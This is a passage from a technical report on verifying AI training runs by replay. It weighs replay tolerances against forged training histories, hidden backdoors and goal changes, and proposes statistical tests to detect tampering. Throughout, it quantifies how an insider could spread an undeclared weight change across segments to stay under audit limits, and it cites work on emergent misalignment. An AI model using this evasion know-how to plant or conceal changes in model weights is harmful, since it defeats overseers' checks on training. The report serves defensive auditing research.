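where d_ref is, as before, the distance between two independently trained models. If δ is below the replay error, honest trainers fail. If it is near d_ref, the auditor would accept a model that has nothing to do with the declared run. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, state the upper condition more strictly, as δ far below d_ref.

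A tolerance far below d_ref can still allow a large change in the weights. Fang and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 network repeatedly with different random starts and data orders. The final weights had an L2 length of about 55.5, and pairs of models were about 71.5 apart (d_ref). These figures imply an angle of about 80 degrees between two models, close to the 90 degrees expected for random directions. A tolerance of 10% of d_ref would be about 7.1, which is 13% of the length of the weights.

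The upper limit suits the purpose of proof-of-learning, which is to check whether somebody did the training. An auditor looking for tampering needs a much lower limit, set at the smallest change that could install a backdoor or alter the model's goals.

The lower limit also rises when the auditor checks many segments. If 99% of honest replays of each segment fall within its tolerance, an honest trainer should expect about eight failures across 780 segments. The auditor can raise δ until failures are rare, which gives an insider more room to tamper in every segment, or keep δ low and investigate each failure with another replay. The second option is usually better for detecting tampering, if the auditor has the resources for repeat replays.

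As a shortcut, Jia and colleagues also suggest setting δ to the average size of a few gradient updates. This bases the tolerance on how far training moves the weights rather than on how far honest replays differ. If the replay error is a thousandth of an update, the shortcut makes δ a thousand times larger than it needs to be.

### When the minimum exceeds the maximum

Fang and colleagues proved two results about the best tolerance for a single step. Repeating the step honestly many times from the same checkpoint produces updates that scatter around an average. The auditor accepts any update within a distance δ of that average.

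- **Minimum threshold.** Choose the share τ of honest updates that the auditor must accept, such as 99%. There is a smallest δ that accepts this share.
- **Maximum threshold.** Choose the largest share λ of forged updates that the auditor can afford to accept, such as 1%. For a given distribution of forged updates, there is a largest δ that keeps to this limit.

If the minimum tolerance is below the maximum, the auditor can meet both targets and should use the minimum, which leaves the least room for forgery. If the minimum is above the maximum, no tolerance meets both. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that accepting 99% of honest updates requires δ to be at least 0.05, but more than 1% of forgeries pass once δ exceeds 0.03. Any δ small enough to catch 99% of forgeries would then reject too many honest updates.

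The auditor then has to relax one of the targets or change the conditions that produced the conflict. Using the trainer's type of GPU or replaying fewer steps lowers the minimum. A different distance measure might separate honest and forged updates better. If none of this works, the auditor cannot determine from distances alone whether someone tampered with the run, and needs other evidence or an exact replay.

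The proofs show that these thresholds exist but not how to find them, and Fang and colleagues call constructing an optimal check an open problem. The proofs also rely on assumptions that fit some audits poorly. They centre the tolerance on the average honest update, but an auditor who replays once has only one honest update to compare against. They also assume that honest results vary continuously, but with deterministic routines each type of GPU gives one exact answer. In that case, the auditor does better to compare the trainer's weights with each of those answers than to use one tolerance wide enough to cover them all.

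The maximum threshold also depends on a distribution of forged updates, but an insider doesn't choose updates at random. An insider who knows δ can choose a change just small enough to stay within it.

### Forged training histories

Published attacks on proof-of-learning succeeded against tolerances that were loose and fixed for the whole run. After their first attack failed, Zhang and colleagues developed two more and tested them with k = 100 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ten classes of ImageNet. Their forger had the finished weights and could alter the training data. When the length of the forged record was within certain ranges, the forgeries gave smaller errors than honest records and took less time than real training.

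Fang and colleagues found an attack that is more than 40 times faster and works against any fixed tolerance. It relies on a record in which the weights hardly move during a segment. The trainer's claimed update and the auditor's replayed update are then both much shorter than δ, so the distance between them is also below δ, even if they point in unrelated directions. In their tests, with δ at 0.008 of d_ref, the forgeries passed even though the auditor checked every update. The two thresholds conflict here because the forger can make the error as small as necessary, so any fixed δ large enough for honest trainers also lets the forgery through.

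The two groups' results on CIFAR-100 conflict. According to Fang and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues used k = 100 and δ = 0.1 (as a fraction of d_ref), which lets a model drift by 10% of the distance to an unrelated model in 100 steps. When Fang and colleagues cut both numbers tenfold, the attack no longer worked. In a blog post, *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?*, Fang, Jia and colleagues add that the auditor, not the trainer, should choose k, and that the honest errors in the attack paper were about ten times smaller than those in the original study. They had seen errors that small only when they created and checked a record on the same machine, and they suspect that Zhang and colleagues did the same.

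The objection about k is sound advice but a little unfair as criticism. Jia and colleagues wrote that one checkpoint per epoch, or k = 390, was adequate, and in their procedure the trainer supplies k when creating a record. Zhang and colleagues chose a shorter, and therefore stricter, segment and presented it as a hard test of their attack. Their experiments on four types of GPU compare how long forging takes, so they don't resolve the suspicion about a single machine.

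It is also unclear why the attack failed after the tenfold cut. When Fang and colleagues reimplemented it in another experiment, it passed verification on CIFAR-100 with δ = 0.008, below the 0.01 that a tenfold cut would give. A small tolerance alone therefore doesn't seem to stop the attack, and the segment length probably matters too. Their own attack succeeded without these special settings, so the dispute concerns how practical the earlier attack was, not whether a fixed tolerance is safe. Fang and colleagues include some of the designers of proof-of-learning, which makes their negative conclusion about the scheme more convincing.

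Suliman and colleagues reached a related conclusion about forged training data. When they set the threshold by carefully measuring honest errors, they could consistently detect the attacks they examined. Earlier papers on such attacks had reported non-zero errors without establishing whether an auditor should accept errors of that size.

All these attacks faked a training history without planting a backdoor or changing a model's goals, so their success does not show that a harmful change fits inside a well-chosen tolerance. Defences against forgery, such as committing to the data in advance, do little against an insider who edits a checkpoint after honest training.

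The weakness of a fixed tolerance does carry over. The tolerance has to cover the noisiest segment of the run, so it is looser than necessary for all the others. Keeping δ secret offers little protection, because an insider with access to the hardware can estimate it by running the auditor's calibration.

### Tolerances that change during training

Zhang and colleagues observed that honest replay errors are usually larger early in training than later, when the model has nearly converged, so they suggested larger tolerances for early stages and smaller ones for late stages. They also admitted that a forger could respond by placing the late checkpoints closer together. Stage-dependent tolerances therefore fail against forged histories, but they help against an insider who wants to install a particular behaviour, because the insider can't shrink the edit indefinitely. Calibrating each segment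 separately, as recommended earlier, is a finer version of the same approach.

Fang and colleagues proposed scaling the tolerance to the updates themselves. Let g be the trainer's update over a segment, which is the trainer's final weights minus the starting checkpoint, and let g′ be the auditor's replayed update from the same start. The leftover difference is then g − g′, and the auditor accepts if

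‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

where ‖ ‖ is L2 length and α is a number that the auditor chooses. When the weights barely move, the tolerance becomes tiny too. With α = 1, this rule rejected both the new forgeries and the earlier ones in all of their tests. It also accepted honest training with a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual in each of five runs, so small honest updates did not cause false alarms.

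Taking the smaller of the two lengths matters because the trainer controls g. If the tolerance depended on g alone, with α = 1, an insider could add a change of any length at right angles to the honest update. The change would lengthen g, and the tolerance would always grow enough to cover it.

### What the rule permits when α = 1

The rule also limits the angle θ between the two updates. Call the shorter length a and the longer one b. By the law of cosines,

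‖g − g′‖² = a² + b² − 2ab cos θ

With α = 1, the auditor accepts only if this is less than a². Subtracting a² from both sides gives b² < 2ab cos θ, and so

cos θ > b / 2a

Since b is at least as large as a, the right-hand side is at least 1/2, so the angle must be below 60 degrees. For smaller values of α, the same reasoning gives cos θ > 1 − α²/2, which limits the angle to 29 degrees for α = 0.5, 5.7 degrees for α = 0.1 and 0.57 degrees for α = 0.01.

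A limit of 60 degrees is enough to stop the forgeries, because two unrelated updates in a model with hundreds of thousands of weights are almost always close to right angles. If the updates have equal length, the distance between them is about 1.41 times that length, which is over the limit because updates 60 degrees apart differ by exactly one length.

The same limit does very little to stop an insider who does all the declared training and also adds an undeclared change. Suppose the honest update has length 1 and the undeclared change has length 0.99, at right angles to it. The segment passes because the difference between the two updates is 0.99 and the shorter one has length 1, even though the angle between them is about 45 degrees. If a segment moves the weights by 0.5 and honest replays differ by 0.001, α = 1 allows an undeclared change about 500 times the replay error.

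The auditor therefore has to set α from measured replay errors. Nguyen and colleagues do something close to this by setting the tolerances described earlier as fractions of the distance the weights move in the auditor's replay. If the trainer never computed a segment and left the weights unchanged, the error is exactly 1, and the segment fails under any limit below 1. But some of their limits were loose. In one segment, the trainer computed only the first 35 of 50 steps and faked the rest, and the segment passed under a limit of 0.65 with an error of 0.58. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that loose limits leave less margin against tampering that alters a segment only slightly.

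A small α could make honest segments fail late in training. Trainers usually lower the learning rate towards the end, so updates shrink, but the gaps between neighbouring floating-point values stay the same. The replay error may then become a larger fraction of the update. The test with the reduced learning rate doesn't rule this out, since it used α = 1. An auditor can avoid the problem by using the calibrated distance for each segment as the main limit and keeping the update-relative rule as a second condition, mainly to catch records in which the weights hardly move.

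Varying the tolerance also gives an insider a reason to tamper where it is widest. A segment with a high learning rate or unusually noisy replays has a wider tolerance, and an insider who helps set the training schedule could arrange for one. The auditor should therefore calculate how much undeclared change the segment with the widest tolerance would allow, because an average over the run would understate it.

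## Estimating whether a backdoor or goal change would fit

An insider needs an undeclared change that is large enough to alter the model's behaviour but small enough to pass the audit. In published experiments on image classifiers, adding a working backdoor moved the weights by an L2 distance of about 0.9 to 4, roughly 2% to 5% of the distance between two independently trained models. Changes of that size fit easily within the looser tolerances in the proof-of-learning literature. They are more than a thousand times larger than the error from carefully replaying a single honest step, but an insider can spread a change over many segments. There is less evidence on goal changes, and nobody seems to have tested either backdoors or goal changes against a measured replay error.

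### Few weights or a small distance

Studies of backdoors often report how many weights changed, but a replay measures how far the weights moved, and the count doesn't determine the distance. Flipping one bit of an FP32 weight of 0.01 can move it by about a billionth or turn it into 3 × 10³⁶, depending on the bit. *Evil from Within* (2023) describes a backdoor in a traffic-sign recognition system that affects only 30 weights, or 0.069% of the total. The stored weights don't move at all in this attack, because a tampered chip substitutes the 30 values while the model runs, so comparing checkpoints could not detect it.

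A backdoor that changes very few weights can move a model almost as far, in L2 distance, as one that changes nearly all of them. In *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2021) compared several ways of adding a backdoor to ResNet-34, an image classifier with about 21 million weights, using CIFAR-10. (This is a different group from the Zhang, Liu and colleagues who forged training records.) The L2 distance was 1.510 for a method that changes nearly every weight and 1.449 for one that changes very few.

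Earlier work on the sparse method reported changing between one in ten million and one in 100,000 weights on CIFAR-10. If the higher rate held for ResNet-34, about 210 weights would each have moved by about 0.1. In the dense version, the typical weight moved by about 0.0003. Only a limit on the largest change to any one weight would distinguish the sparse version from the dense one.

### Backdoors under a limit on each weight

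In *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, Garg, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tried to add a backdoor to trained models without changing any weight by more than a fixed limit. They tested three sizes of ResNet on CIFAR-10. The trigger was a small black patch in the corner of an image, and the backdoor succeeded if the model then classified the image as a dog.

| Network | Limit per weight | Backdoor success | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | L2 change, as a share of the weights' length |
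|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0.002 | 18.1% | 4.7 | 1.76% |
| ResNet-20 | 0.005 | 90.6% | 4.2 | 4.20% |
| ResNet-20 | 0.01 | 99.8% | 1.7 | 6.88% |
| ResNet-32 | 0.002 | 36.8% | 4.1 | 2.24% |
| ResNet-32 | 0.005 | 99.4% | 1.9 | 4.80% |
| ResNet-56 | 0.002 | 75.4% | 3.9 | 2.90% |
| ResNet-56 | 0.005 | 99.9% | 1.3 | 5.65% |

Deeper networks needed less movement per weight. That is a bad sign for audits of large models, although three small networks are weak evidence for a trend. The tightest limit lowered accuracy by about four points in every network, which an auditor who knew what accuracy to expect would notice. Looser limits lowered it less because the optimiser could change the weights more to recover accuracy.

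Text classifiers needed smaller relative changes. With each weight's change limited to 0.01, backdoors in two kinds of network succeeded on 92% to 100% of triggered sentences across three tasks. The L2 change was about 0.5% of the weights' length in the convolutional network and about 2.3% in the recurrent network. Accuracy changes ranged from a loss of about four points on film reviews to a slight gain on a task that separates subjective from objective sentences.

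Garg and colleagues suggest that rounding errors from a change of hardware or number format could hide such edits. In their example, converting from 16 bits to 8 changes a weight by about a third. This is a reasonable concern for somebody who downloads a compressed model, but it overstates how much a replay could hide, because honest replays of a few steps differ by far less.

### Smaller distances in a larger network

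Zhang, Lyu and colleagues report absolute L2 distances, which makes their results the most useful for an auditor. The clean ResNet-34 classified 94.72% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. The table shows some of the backdoored versions.

| Starting point and data | Constraint | L2 distance from clean model | Backdoor success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, 640 images | Penalty on distance | 0.879 | 93.5% | 93.68% |
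| Clean model, 640 images | Keep outputs on ordinary images the same | 1.331 | 97.3% | 94.41% |
| Clean model, 640 images | None | 1.510 | 97.6% | 93.58% |
| Clean model, all training data | Penalty on distance | 1.096 | 98.2% | 94.22% |
| Clean model, all training data | None | 2.109 | 99.4% | 94.79% |
| Random weights, all training data | None | 44.10 | 99.6% | 94.74% |

Backdoored models stayed close to the clean model even when the method did not require it. The unconstrained version with all the training data ended 2.1 from the clean model and lost no accuracy, so an accuracy check would not have detected it. The version trained from random weights ended 44.1 away, which roughly approximates the distance between independently trained models of this architecture. On that scale, the smallest working backdoor had a size of about 0.02.

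These distances are upper limits on what an insider needs, because only the two penalised versions were designed to keep the distance small, and neither was designed to find the smallest change that would still work. Srivastava and colleagues found a distance of 133.2 between models trained on differently shuffled data, about 150 times the distance for the smallest backdoor here, although they used a different network.

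### Handcrafted backdoors and later training

An insider can also insert a backdoor by editing weights directly, without any training. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, did this to classifiers of handwritten digits, house numbers, CIFAR-10 images and faces. The backdoors succeeded on at least 96% of triggered inputs and lowered accuracy by at most about three points. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 was 92% accurate before and after the edit, and its backdoor worked every time. The method needed 50 to 250 example images and no access to the training data, and the researchers list a company insider as a possible attacker.

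The edits changed a small share of the weights, by larger amounts than earlier methods did, but kept each weight within the normal range for its layer. An auditor who inspected only the finished model would therefore see no outliers, but the edited weights would stand out to an auditor who could compare them with replayed values. The study describes its edits by the neurons and filters they affect, which can't be converted into an L2 distance.

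Hong and colleagues state that random noise erases backdoors made of many small changes, such as those of Garg and colleagues, while handcrafted ones survive. They have good evidence that handcrafted ones survive. When they added random noise to the weights until accuracy fell by 5%, the backdoors still worked on at least 98% of triggered inputs in every model they tested. That test did not include ResNet-18, and they give no matching figures for small, spread-out changes. It is plausible that large noise erases such changes, and even the smallest noise they used was large. Its standard deviation of 0.01 per weight would move ResNet-34's weights by about 46 in total, some 50 times the size of the smallest backdoor in the table above.

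Replay error makes the auditor's copy of the weights differ from the trainer's, but it does not change the trainer's copy. A backdoor that heavy noise would destroy can therefore survive an audit. The greater risk to an edit made in the middle of a run is that later training could undo it.

The evidence on whether later training removes a backdoor is mixed. Hong and colleagues trained their backdoored models for five more epochs on clean data, and the handcrafted backdoors still worked on 88% to 100% of triggered inputs. In some cases the extra training also restored the accuracy lost to the edit, which would help an insider who edited a checkpoint well before the end of the run. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues found that further training on 2,000 images only partly removed a backdoor that lay close to the clean model, and failed to remove the version that preserved the model's ordinary outputs.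 The same training did remove the backdoor from the model trained from random weights, although Hong and colleagues expected small, spread-out changes to be easier to remove. A stronger method, in which a second clean model guided the training, removed nearly all of the backdoors.

Both groups continued training from finished models. In the middle of a run, the higher learning rate moves the weights much further and may erase more of the tampering. This gives an insider a reason to wait until the learning rate has fallen, so tolerances should be especially tight for the last segments.

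### Backdoors that depend on the GPU

Möller and colleagues built backdoors that need no trigger in the input. The altered model classifies a chosen image differently on two types of GPU. They tested three ImageNet classifiers (a ResNet-18, an EfficientNetV2-S and a vision transformer) on five NVIDIA platforms, with 100 attempts for each pair of platforms. In FP32, the average success rate was at least 94% for almost every combination. The attack failed for ResNet-18 between an ordinary A100 and a virtualised one because the two gave bit-identical results. The backdoored models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance.

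These backdoors affect very few inputs. In one model, the success rate stayed above 50% for up to four chosen images, then fell sharply with more. They are also fragile. After a single step of ordinary training, about 6% of the backdoors still worked in the vision transformer, 0.3% in ResNet-18 and none in EfficientNet. Running an FP32 model in mixed precision reduced the success rate to between 10% and 25%.

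An insider would therefore have to add such a backdoor to the last checkpoint or to the released model. An auditor can respond by always replaying the final segment and confirming that the released weights are identical to the last checkpoint. Testing the model's behaviour on one type of GPU would not be enough.

The method kept its main adjustment to the weights small and combined it with either five flipped bits or a reordering of the weights. These descriptions don't give an L2 distance, so the total change is hard to compare with a tolerance. Reordering leaves the model's function unchanged in exact arithmetic but can change many weights by a large amount, so a comparison of weights would probably catch that version.

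### A comparison for ResNets on CIFAR-10

The replay and backdoor studies use ResNets on CIFAR-10, but their network sizes and units differ. The table gives their results as L2 distances. The ResNet-20 conversions use two measurements by Fang and colleagues: the weights have a length of 55.5, and independently trained models are 71.5 apart (d_ref).

| Quantity | Network | L2 distance | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
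| Honest replay of one step | ResNet-20 | about 0.07 | Conversion: 0.001 of d_ref |
| Honest record in the forgery study | ResNet-20 (assumed) | about 2.4 | Conversion: 0.033 of d_ref |
| Honest whole run, deterministic routines | ResNet-20 | about 41 | Conversion: 0.569 of d_ref |
| Honest whole run, different GPU types | ResNet-50 or GPT-2 (unspecified) | 1.1 | Direct measurement |
| Tolerance of 0.01 of d_ref | ResNet-20 | about 0.7 | Conversion |
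| Tolerance of 0.1 of d_ref | ResNet-20 | about 7.2 | Conversion |
| Unsuccessful backdoor (18%) | ResNet-20 | about 1.0 | Conversion: 1.76% of the weights' length |
| Backdoor with 91% success | ResNet-20 | about 2.3 | Conversion: 4.20% of the weights' length |
| Backdoor with 99.8% success | ResNet-20 | about 3.8 | Conversion: 6.88% of the weights' length |
| Backdoor with 93% success | ResNet-34 | 0.88 | Direct measurement |
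| Handcrafted backdoor with 100% success | ResNet-18 | missing | No L2 figure |

The weight vector of the ResNet-20 that Garg and colleagues attacked may have had a different length from those that Fang and colleagues measured, but a separate calculation suggests that the conversion is not far off. ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights. If none moves by more than 0.005, the L2 distance is at most 0.005 × √270,000, or about 2.6, just above the converted figure of 2.3.

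The figure of 0.07 for one honest step is much less reliable. Jia and colleagues reported it as 0.001 of d_ref with an uncertainty of the same size, so the true value could be far smaller. Suliman and colleagues measured about 10⁻⁷ for one FP32 step of VGGmini on CIFAR-10, and 0.0006 in BF16. They used another network and kept the learning rate at 0.01, but those differences can hardly explain why their FP32 figure is several hundred thousand times smaller than 0.07. A careful auditor should probably expect an error much closer to what Suliman and colleagues measured.

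With these reservations, the answer depends mostly on how the auditor sets up the replay.

- **Loose tolerance.** At 0.1 of d_ref, every backdoor in the table with a known distance fits inside a single segment, with room to spare.
- **Tighter tolerance.** At 0.01 of d_ref, none of the working backdoors fits inside a single segment. The ResNet-20 backdoor with 91% success would need at least four segments. The smallest ResNet-34 backdoor would need at least two, if 44.1 is a fair estimate of d_ref for that network.
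- **Long segments.** The honest error in the forgery study is about as large as the ResNet-20 backdoor with 91% success. No tolerance on L2 distance alone could accept that honest record and reliably reject the backdoor.
- **Single steps with measured errors.** The smallest working backdoor is about 1,500 times the BF16 error for one step of VGGmini, and about nine million times the FP32 error. It could not pass unless the insider divided it into many pieces.

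Differences between GPU types over a whole run are also large enough to matter. If Srivastava and colleagues' figure of 1.1 comes from their ResNet-50, which has 23 million weights, two honest runs of that network ended further apart than a clean ResNet-34 and its smallest backdoored version.

The comparisons in this section use numbers from separate studies. Garg and colleagues, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues and Hong and colleagues measured backdoors without replaying any training. Suliman and colleagues compared an attack with measured replay errors, but the attack substituted training data rather than planting a backdoor. A direct test would measure one network's replay error for segments of several lengths on several GPUs, then find the smallest backdoor that still works in that network. On CIFAR-10 this would take little compute, and it would replace most of the conversions in the table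 with measurements.

### How allowances add up across segments

The auditor restarts every segment from the trainer's own checkpoint, so each replay measures only the change that the insider added in that segment. Let Cⱼ be the trainer's checkpoint after segment j, and let Tⱼ stand for the declared training in that segment. An insider who adds a change vⱼ saves

Cⱼ = Tⱼ(Cⱼ₋₁) + vⱼ

The auditor replays the segment from Cⱼ₋₁, which gives Tⱼ(Cⱼ₋₁) plus some replay error, and compares the result with Cⱼ. Cⱼ₋₁ already contains all the earlier changes, so they cancel in the comparison. If the replay error is negligible, the segment passes whenever the length of vⱼ is at most δ.

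Now let Dⱼ be the distance and direction between the trainer's checkpoint and the one that honest training from the start would have reached. Suppose that each segment of training multiplies an existing difference by a number a. Then

Dⱼ = aDⱼ₋₁ + vⱼ

If training neither shrinks nor amplifies the difference, a = 1 and the total after m segments is v₁ + v₂ + … + vₘ. If every change has length δ and points the same way, the total has length mδ, or 1,000δ after 1,000 segments.

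Independent random changes mostly cancel. The squared length of their sum is the sum of their squared lengths plus cross terms between each pair, and the cross terms average to zero. The expected squared length is therefore mδ², so the typical length is √m × δ, or about 32δ after 1,000 segments. Changes that all push in the same direction would add up to 1,000δ over the same segments, which is about 32 times as far.

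The total depends heavily on the assumption that a = 1, as the table for 1,000 segments shows.

| Effect of each segment on an existing difference | Consistent push | Random changes |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks it by 10% | 10δ | 2.3δ |
| Shrinks it by 1% | 100δ | 7δ |
| Leaves it unchanged | 1,000δ | 32δ |
| Enlarges it by 0.1% | about 1,700δ | about 56δ |

In real training, a differs between directions because it depends on the curvature of the loss, as does the growth of replay error. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, the change a backdoor needs is largest along directions where the loss on clean data curves least. Ordinary training has the least tendency to undo changes in those directions. So a = 1 may be a fair assumption for a trigger that hardly ever occurs in the training data, although nobody has measured a for a change built up over a run.

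Weight decay, a common setting that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, shrinks changes in all directions. With typical values (a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0001), it removes about 0.1% of a difference every 100 steps. Over the 780 segments of the CIFAR-10 run described earlier, a consistent push would reach about 540δ instead of 780δ, which is too small a reduction to protect the auditor.

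Replay error also takes up less of the tolerance than one might expect. The earlier example assumed the worst case for the insider, in which the replay error and the undeclared change point the same way. In a model with millions of weights, a random error is almost always close to a right angle to any chosen direction. By Pythagoras, an error of length r and a change of length v then give a measured distance of √(r² + v²), so the insider can usually add

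v = √(δ² − r²)

With r = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the insider can add a change of 0.046 rather than 0.03. Even if the auditor sets δ only 10% above the replay error, the insider can add a change about 46% as large as that error in every segment. Rounding errors are not perfectly random, so the exact figure would vary.

The smallest backdoor in ResNet-34 had a size of 0.88. If a = 1, the tolerance δ would have to be below about 0.0011 per segment to keep a consistent push below that size over 780 segments of 100 steps. In BF16, a single honest step of VGGmini produced an error of 0.0006, so an honest segment of 100 steps would probably exceed the limit. In FP32, the error per step was about 10⁻⁷, so it could grow about ten-thousandfold over a segment and stay within the limit. An auditor could probably use a tolerance this tight for a small FP32 run, but probably not for a BF16 run replayed on different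 hardware.

An auditor can respond by replaying several segments in a row without restarting from the trainer's checkpoints. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each segment adds an honest error of 0.02 in a random direction and an insider adds a push of 0.01 in a constant direction. Over one segment, the push raises the distance only from 0.020 to 0.022, which the auditor would hardly notice. Over ten segments replayed as one, the honest error grows to about 0.063 and the push to 0.10, so the distance is 0.118, nearly twice what honest error alone would produce. This works only while honest error grows more slowly than the push, so it fails if training strongly amplifies rounding differences.

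### Evidence on goal changes

Recent work on language models suggests that narrow training can be enough to cause a goal change, even though a goal change affects many inputs and might be expected to require a larger change in the weights than a backdoor does. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code. In another version of the experiment, the misaligned answers appeared only when the prompt contained a trigger.

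*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports similar effects from a single rank-1 adapter. An adapter is a small trainable addition to a weight matrix, and at rank 1 it is the product of one column of numbers and one row. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, the adapter has only 8,000 trainable numbers, but adding it to the model changes all 16 million entries of the matrix. Low rank therefore doesn't limit how many weights change or how far they move, because the adapter can be scaled to any size.

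These experiments show that broad changes in behaviour can have a simple form, but they don't establish how small the L2 distance can be, which an auditor would need to know. The models that misbehaved gave misaligned answers only some of the time. An insider might need a larger change to create a reliable secret loyalty, or a smaller one if a slight tendency were enough.

As a made-up example, suppose the adapter changes each of the 16 million entries in one matrix by 0.0001. The L2 distance is then 0.0001 × √16,000,000, or 0.4. For a model with a billion weights, the honest BF16 error for one step is about 0.008 by the earlier rough extrapolation, so the change is 50 times the honest error for the whole model. At the same error per weight, the honest error within this matrix would be about 0.001, and the change is 400 times that. A separate tolerance for each matrix would therefore make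 this goal change eight times easier to see. An insider would have to spread the change over at least 50 one-step segments to stay within the honest error for the whole model, or about 400 to stay within the honest error for the matrix.

Later training may work against a goal change more than against a backdoor. A change that alters the model's answers to ordinary inputs affects the loss whenever the training data contain similar inputs, and gradient steps then push the weights back. A backdoor avoids this correction because its trigger is rare. A goal change would also avoid it if it affected behavior only in situations missing from the remaining training data, and for language models the final stages of training cover a much narrower range of text than the earlier ones.

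## Testing the leftover difference, or discarding it

A tolerance limits only the length of the leftover difference. The auditor can also check how the difference's entries are spread over the weights, what pattern they form within each matrix, and whether they point the same way in one segment after another. If honest error is close to random, these checks can find changes ten or more times smaller than the error. Theorists have proved that no practical test of a model's weights can detect some backdoors, but most of those proofs apply to an observer who knows less than an auditor with a replay. The auditor can also discard the difference without testing it, by releasing the replayed weights instead of the trainer's.

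### Scoring the difference against honest repeats

The auditor compares the trainer's leftover difference with the differences between pairs of honest replays from calibration. For each pair, the auditor subtracts one set of weights from the other, always in the same order (the trainer's type of hardware minus the auditor's), and scores the result. The auditor scores the trainer's leftover difference in the same way. With 99 separate honest pairs, an honest trainer has a 1% chance of scoring higher than all of them. This holds whatever the distribution of honest error, as long as the honest pairs are comparable with the trainer's run. Running five such tests raises the chance of a false alarm to as much as 5%.

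A useful score is the share of the leftover difference's squared length that lies in its largest entries. Suppose an insider's change is half as long as the honest error and at right angles to it. The total distance then rises by only 12%, which would usually pass. But if the change affects 1,000 weights out of a billion, those weights account for 20% of the squared length. Under bell-curve noise, the 1,000 largest entries would account for about 0.003%. The auditor can also calculate this share for each layer.

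A second score measures whether the difference within a weight matrix has low rank, meaning that a few column-times-row products account for most of it. The singular values of the difference give the sizes of these products. Suppose a 4,000-by-4,000 matrix has an honest error of length 0.001, the figure estimated earlier for one BF16 step. If that error is random noise, its largest singular value is about 0.00003. A rank-1 change of length 0.0001 would raise the total distance by only 0.5%, but it would produce a singular value about three times as large as any from the noise.

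In the earlier example of a goal change, an insider needed about 400 segments to hide a rank-1 adapter within the honest error for the matrix. The insider would need about 25,000 segments to keep the change below about 0.000016 per segment, the level at which singular values reveal it.

### Agreement between segments

A change built up over many segments grows fastest if the insider pushes in the same direction each time. The auditor can look for this by adding the leftover differences from N segments. If each contains a constant push of length p and an honest error of length r in an independent random direction, the pushes add up to Np and the errors to about √N × r. These totals are equal when N = (r/p)².

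The following calculation is original and uses made-up numbers, with r = 1 and p = 0.1.

| Segments added | Total push | Typical total honest error | Typical length of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.005 |
| 25 | 2.5 | 5 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 14.1 |
| 400 | 40 | 20 | 44.7 |

In any one segment, the push lengthens the leftover difference by half a percent. Over 400 segments, the sum of these differences is more than twice as long as honest error alone would make it. Computing this sum requires no new replays, since the auditor already has the leftover difference for every segment checked.

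Comparing directions can be far more sensitive than comparing lengths. In a model with a million weights, the cosine of the angle between two random directions typically differs from zero by about 0.001. With the numbers above, the shared push gives two leftover differences a cosine of about 0.01, ten times the typical random value, so two segments would be enough to detect it. A push only 1% as large as the honest error would need 10,000 segments to match the length of the total honest error, but averaging the cosines over all pairs would reveal it after about 43 segments.

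An insider could avoid a shared direction by splitting the change into perpendicular pieces, but each piece would then have to be longer. For the smallest ResNet-34 backdoor, spread over 780 segments, each piece would need to be 0.0315 long, about 28 times the 0.0011 calculated earlier for a constant push. Tests of direction and length therefore work best together.

### What is unknown about honest error

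These figures depend on honest error being close to random, which there are good reasons to doubt. In a fully connected layer, each training example contributes one column-times-row product to the gradient. With a batch of 100 examples, rounding errors carried over from other layers change that layer's gradient by a matrix of rank at most 200, so honest error in a large matrix may itself have low rank. Training also amplifies differences along some directions more than others, so errors from different segments could point the same way. Errors could also point the same way if two types of GPU consistently round certain sums differently.

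The checkpoint's format also affects the shape of the leftover difference. In the earlier example of a billion weights saved in BF16, an honest run and its replay differed in only about 160,000 of them, and a test that assumed bell-curve noise would flag that honest difference.

Systematic honest error would be a particular problem for the test of direction, because it grows with N just as a push does. If honest differences from separate segments had an average cosine of 0.02, the push in the example, with its cosine of 0.01, would no longer stand out. The auditor could measure the systematic part in calibration and subtract it, but the number of replays would limit the precision. No published study appears to have measured the rank of honest replay error, its concentration, or its agreement between segments. Researchers could measure all three on a small model with existing checkpoints,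 but until then the sensitivities above are best cases.

### Backdoors that escape inspection

Even perfect knowledge of honest error might not be enough if an insider can design a change to look exactly like noise. Three papers prove that this is possible in certain networks. The first, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), has separate results for observers who can only query a model and for those who can read its weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to pretrained image classifiers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a version that holds even against an observer with unlimited computing power. In the table, an observer is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed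 power of the model's size.

| Result | Observer | Networks | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, digital signatures | Efficient; can query the model but not read its weights | Any | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Efficient; sees weights, training data and random numbers | One hidden layer with random, untrained weights | Certain lattice problems are hard, or Sparse PCA is hard |
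| Choudhary and colleagues | Efficient; sees all weights and may know the clean original | Pretrained classifiers that end in fully connected layers | Sparse PCA is hard; the clean model decides most inputs by a clear margin |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Unlimited computing; sees all weights | Deep networks with a frozen random first layer that compresses whole-number inputs, and well-conditioned later layers | None for undetectability; hard lattice problems for the claim that outsiders cannot exploit the weakness |

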